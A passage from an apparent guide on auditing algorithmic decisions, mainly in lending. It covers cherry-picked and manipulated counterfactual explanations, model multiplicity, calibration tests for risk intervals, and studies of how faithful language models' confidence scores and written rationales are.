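Logging may also change how people review. Underwriters who know that the software records which panels they open could click on every one without reading it. If they have to write a reason only when they override the system, accepting its advice is less work, which could encourage overreliance. Requiring a reason every time removes that difference but invites stock phrases such as "reviewed file, agree with recommendation". Rajhans recommends logging but didn't test how it affects reviewers, so the size of these effects is unknown. A lender could limit them by requiring reasons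 for every override and a random sample of acceptances, and by asking underwriters what they checked and found. A note such as "Employer confirmed 5 years" is quicker to write than a paragraph of justification, and an auditor can verify it with a phone call.

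## How far can an auditor trust a stored interval or counterfactual?

An auditor can phone an employer to verify how long an applicant has worked there, but can't check an interval or a counterfactual that way. Rerunning the stored model with the stored settings shows only that the lender's software produced them. The lender may still have picked the counterfactual that looked best, and the interval may be far too narrow.

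### Choosing which counterfactual to show

Most cases have many valid counterfactuals. The lender could show the loan applicant one with 3.3 years in the job and not mention debt, or one with a debt ratio of 0.28 and not mention job length. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warns that explanations of this kind give decision makers "unchecked power".

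Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much choice of explanation a provider has. They trained two models on each of 40 datasets and explained 200 cases per model with 12 methods, ten of which produce counterfactuals. One case was a 26-year-old Native American woman with a predicted income below $50,000. Nine of the ten found a counterfactual, and six of those nine changed her sex or race. The other three changed only her capital gains, or her capital gains and her age. A lender could leave sex and race out of its explanation by using one of those three.

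The six don't prove that the model used sex or race, because they changed other inputs too. One method that changed her race also raised her capital gains to $8,614, and two others changed the prediction with that increase alone. So a counterfactual can wrongly suggest that the model used an input, as well as hide one that it did use.

For the random forests, an average of 99.6% of inputs were missing from at least one of the available counterfactuals. A high figure is easy to reach, because two counterfactuals that each change a single, different input are enough to bring it to 100%. But it still means that a provider can almost always avoid mentioning a particular input. Brughmans and colleagues add, citing *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), that providers can influence explanations through the training data, the model and the algorithm's settings.

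In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked whether an auditor could catch a provider cherry-picking counterfactuals. They define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if it isn't the best one available under the provider's real ranking rule. In their test, they ran a search with ten random seeds to get up to ten different counterfactuals per case, and a hypothetical provider secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship.

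Whether an auditor could detect a dishonest provider depended on the rule the provider claimed to follow. When the provider claimed to show the closest counterfactual, an auditor who reran all ten seeds found closer ones. When it claimed to show the counterfactual with the fewest changes, ties were common, and the first 10 cases showed no discrepancies, though the first 100 contained 8. At that rate, an auditor who checks 10 random cases has a 43% chance of finding no discrepancies. Checking 36 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

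Comparing the quality of the counterfactuals could not replace rerunning the search. Hinns and colleagues ran 100 pairs of searches with different seeds and barred one search in each pair from changing sensitive inputs. In 25 pairs, the barred search changed fewer inputs on average, so it looked better by a common measure of quality.

A provider can also choose the ranking rule after seeing the results. For the loan applicant, dividing by the median absolute deviation makes the job change smallest, while using percentiles can make the debt change smallest, and both rules are defensible. The auditor should therefore check that the lender adopted its rule and seeds before the decision and used them for every case. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing seeds by policy and agreeing on standard procedures for each sector. They point out that even then, a successful rerun can't rule out that the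 provider tried other procedures and discarded them.

An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses sex can test this more directly by switching the recorded sex in every stored case, leaving everything else unchanged, and counting how many recommendations change. The lender's choice of counterfactuals doesn't affect the result. But this test would miss a model that relies on a stand-in for sex, such as part-time work.

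### Models trained to look fair

Auditors sometimes use counterfactuals to compare groups. If refused women need much larger changes than refused men to get approved, the model may be treating women unfairly. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer can train a model to pass this comparison while still favoring one group. A standard search found similar changes for both groups, but after a slight alteration to the favored group's inputs, it found changes up to 20 times smaller that would get them approved. The manipulated models were no less accurate than ordinary ones, so checking accuracy would not have exposed them.

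Counterfactual searches that improve a solution step by step are vulnerable because they can stop before reaching the best one. An auditor can repeat such a search from several starting points and on slightly altered copies of each case. Large differences between the results are a warning but don't prove bad intent, since an honestly trained network can also produce them. Where feasible, an exact search avoids the problem by proving that no smaller change exists.

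### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even an honest lender has to choose among several models that perform about equally well. In the ovarian tumor experiment by Barreñada and colleagues, models of similar overall quality gave some patients very different risks. A stored interval usually covers only the uncertainty within the chosen model. If the loan formula is right, about 98% of plausible versions of it would refuse the applicant. But a different model that used savings instead of job length might be just as accurate overall and approve them.

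An auditor can ask which other models the developer considered and run the case through each. If five equally accurate models split three to two, the recommendation depended on the developer's choice of model, and neither the interval nor the counterfactual would show this. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* defines counterfactuals over the decisions of groups of models, with examples from law and healthcare. For a loan application, a change that would lead all five models to approve is more informative than one that would change only the decision of the model in use.

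### Comparing intervals with outcomes

An auditor can't tell from one loan whether an interval was right, so they need many cases with known outcomes. The first check is calibration over time. Suppose the model gave 400 borrowers an average default probability of 0.20, and 80 of them defaulted. The total matches the prediction, but if 28 of the first 200 defaulted and 52 of the last 200, the model overestimated risk early on and now underestimates it. Chance alone would usually keep each half within about 11 of the expected 40.

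The same check works for subgroups only if each has enough people. In a group of 50 borrowers with an average probability of 0.20, anything from 5 to 15 defaults would be unremarkable, so a serious error could go unnoticed. An auditor who tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

The auditor can test the intervals themselves by averaging their lower ends and upper ends separately. Suppose these averages are 0.15 and 0.25 for 400 borrowers. If nearly all the intervals contain the true probabilities of default, the expected number of defaults is roughly between 60 and 100. A count of 124 would be too high to explain by chance and would show that many of the intervals were too low. A count of 80 would not prove that the intervals were right, because errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

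The auditor should also check whether the model does worse on cases with wide intervals, by comparing predicted and observed default rates in groups of borrowers with similar inputs, who share the same error. Single outcomes can't show this, because if the displayed probability of 0.20 is the correct mean, 20% of such borrowers default whether their intervals are wide or narrow. In groups of 100 similar borrowers at 0.20, the observed rate should typically differ from the prediction by about 0.06 if the standard error in log-odds is 0.3, and by about 0.15 if it is 0.9. If the gap is no larger in groups with wide intervals than in the others, the widths contain little information. The auditor needs many groups, preferably from several versions of the model, because groups scored by the same formula also share some of their error.

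For a lender, all these tests work best below the threshold of 0.30, because it learns few outcomes for applicants above it.

### An audit of reported confidence

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) applied similar tests to seven language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Such models can sort requests or decide which cases need a human. The software that ran them also returned a "confidence" between 0 and 1. Delaunay found that this number was only a rescaling of the highest probability:

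confidence = (highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where K is the number of permitted answers. An earlier version of the software had used a formula based on entropy. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old formula gives 0.632 and the new one 0.844. With two answers and the loan applicant's probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.10. An auditor who compared confidence scores from before and after the update could conclude that the model had become surer, although its probabilities were the same.

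To test whether the probabilities matched accuracy, Delaunay sorted the answers into ten groups by the probability of the chosen answer. The calibration error is the average gap between that probability and the share of correct answers, weighted by group size. Each test had 300 cases. Two tests asked whether one sentence follows from another, the second with pairs designed to mislead models that rely on matching words. A third used invented emergency patients. The table gives accuracy, followed by calibration error, for three of the models:

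| Model | Ordinary sentences | Misleading sentences | Emergency patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 96.0%; 0.052 | 73.7%; 0.178 | 49.0%; 0.150 |
| Tev1-4B | 93.3%; 0.029 | 93.3%; 0.030 | 98.0%; 0.108 |
| Clef-27B | 92.3%; 0.049 | 92.3%; 0.025 | 100%; 0.073 |

Laya-421M was the most accurate model on ordinary sentences but was right about fewer than half of the patients, so good results on one task are weak evidence of good results on another. The direction of a calibration error also matters. Clef-27B got every patient right and still had a calibration error of 0.073 because its probabilities were too low. Recalibrating on past cases fixed many of these errors. For example, it cut Tev1-4B's calibration error on the emergency patients from 0.108 to 0.013.

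A low calibration error can also hide a dangerous failure in a subgroup. On the question "Does the patient require immediate care?", Laya-421M had the lowest calibration error of the six models compared, 0.025, but it answered no for 85% of patients and missed two thirds of the life-threatening emergencies.

Delaunay also tested whether low confidence marks the answers most likely to be wrong, by setting aside the least confident answers first and measuring how quickly the error rate fell among the rest. The confidence score did exactly as well as the highest probability when the answers stayed separate, as expected from the formula. It did worse for all seven models on a task that combined two answers into one. For example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a confidence of 0.10, even if the last two answers both mean "no" and have a combined probability of 0.60.

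Auditors who rerun such a model need the whole original request, because both the grouping and the wording of questions can change the answers. Asking two questions together instead of separately changed 15.2% of one model's multiple-choice answers. When asked whether patients needed immediate care, several models answered yes for those whose cases were urgent but who were not in immediate danger. Stating this distinction in the question raised one model's accuracy from 71.3% to 96.7%. These results come from one software package, and the invented patients are probably easier to classify than real ones.

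### Rerunning the model on a changed case

An auditor can test a stored counterfactual with one more run of the model. The auditor changes the applicant's time in the job from 2 to 3.3 years, leaves the debt ratio at 0.45, and gets a probability of 0.2994 and a recommendation to approve. A second run at 3.2 years gives a probability of 0.31 and a recommendation to refuse, so 3.3 years is the shortest job length that leads to approval, in steps of 0.1 years. These runs confirm that the counterfactual is true of the model, but the auditor can't tell from them whether the form recorded the wrong job length.

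Software finds a computed counterfactual by running the model on changed cases, so the result is true unless something went wrong. But a language model can write a plausible reason for its decision without checking what it would have decided if the case had been different. Even when researchers asked language models directly for the smallest change that would reverse their decisions, as described earlier, the models often got it wrong.

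Written reasons can still persuade people. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed lay people a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Participants accepted 57.3% of answers without an explanation, 64.5% with the model's reasoning and 66.0% with a justification written afterwards. Most of the increase was in right answers, but 25 people per group is too few to rule out a larger effect on wrong ones.

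An auditor can test both kinds of explanation by rerunning the model, because both imply something about what it would do in a different case. If a written explanation says a language model refused the loan because of "a short time in the job", the auditor also has to decide what would count as long enough. In the loan formula, 3 years would still lead to refusal and 5 years to approval, so the same reason could pass or fail depending on the edit. Language models can also give different answers to the same request, in which case the auditor should run both the original and edited requests several times.

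*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) ran this test on systems that decide whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. Most of the systems were language models that gave a decision with written reasons. The paper's own system, VERDICT, uses language models to translate the trial's rules and the patient's record into formal conditions. A logic solver then derives the decision and finds the smallest set of conditions that would have to change to reverse it. A language model writes up the solver's results for the clinician.

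For each patient whom a system had judged ineligible, the test went as follows:

1. Extract the system's stated reasons for ineligibility.
2. Have a language model edit the patient's record just enough to remove those reasons.
3. Have another language model check the edit, and drop the case if the edit fails.
4. Run the original system on the edited record and count how often the decision changes to eligible.

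One clinician then reviewed a sample of the edits without knowing which system they came from. The last column estimates how often the decision would change if the test included only edits the clinician considered valid.

| System | Decision changed | Edits the clinician judged valid | Adjusted rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 7 of 15 | 80.9% (56.0–95.0%) |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | 72.7% (65.0–82.3%) |
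| TrialGPT | 61.1% | 14 of 16 | 55.3% (41.4–61.4%) |
| LLMMatch, asked what would have to change | 57.7% | 14 of 16 | 55.8% (44.1–66.9%) |
| LLMMatch | 48.9% | 14 of 18 | 51.4% (39.8–67.9%) |
| ZSPM | 26.6% | 16 of 18 | 24.1% (17.4–29.7%) |

Removing every reason listed in a language model's explanation often left its decision unchanged. Some of those reasons may have been true but incomplete. A model that rejects a patient for both age and medication, but lists only age, will still reject the patient after an edit to the age. Either way, a clinician who relied on the stated reasons would misunderstand what kept the patient out of the trial. Prompting LLMMatch directly for what would have to change helped only a little.

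VERDICT's lead is less certain than it looks in the first column. The clinician judged fewer than half of the sampled VERDICT edits valid, and the adjusted rate has a very wide interval. The automatic check had already rejected a third of VERDICT's edits, compared with 5% for LLMMatch. The test used synthetic patient records and did not check whether removing the stated grounds for eligibility would make an eligible patient ineligible.

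VERDICT's solver computes the listed conditions so that changing them always reverses the decision in the formal version of a case. This guarantee doesn't cover the language model's translation of the patient's record into that version. If the model misreads a laboratory result, the solver will derive the same wrong decision every time an auditor reruns it. To find the error, the auditor has to compare the formal conditions with the original record.
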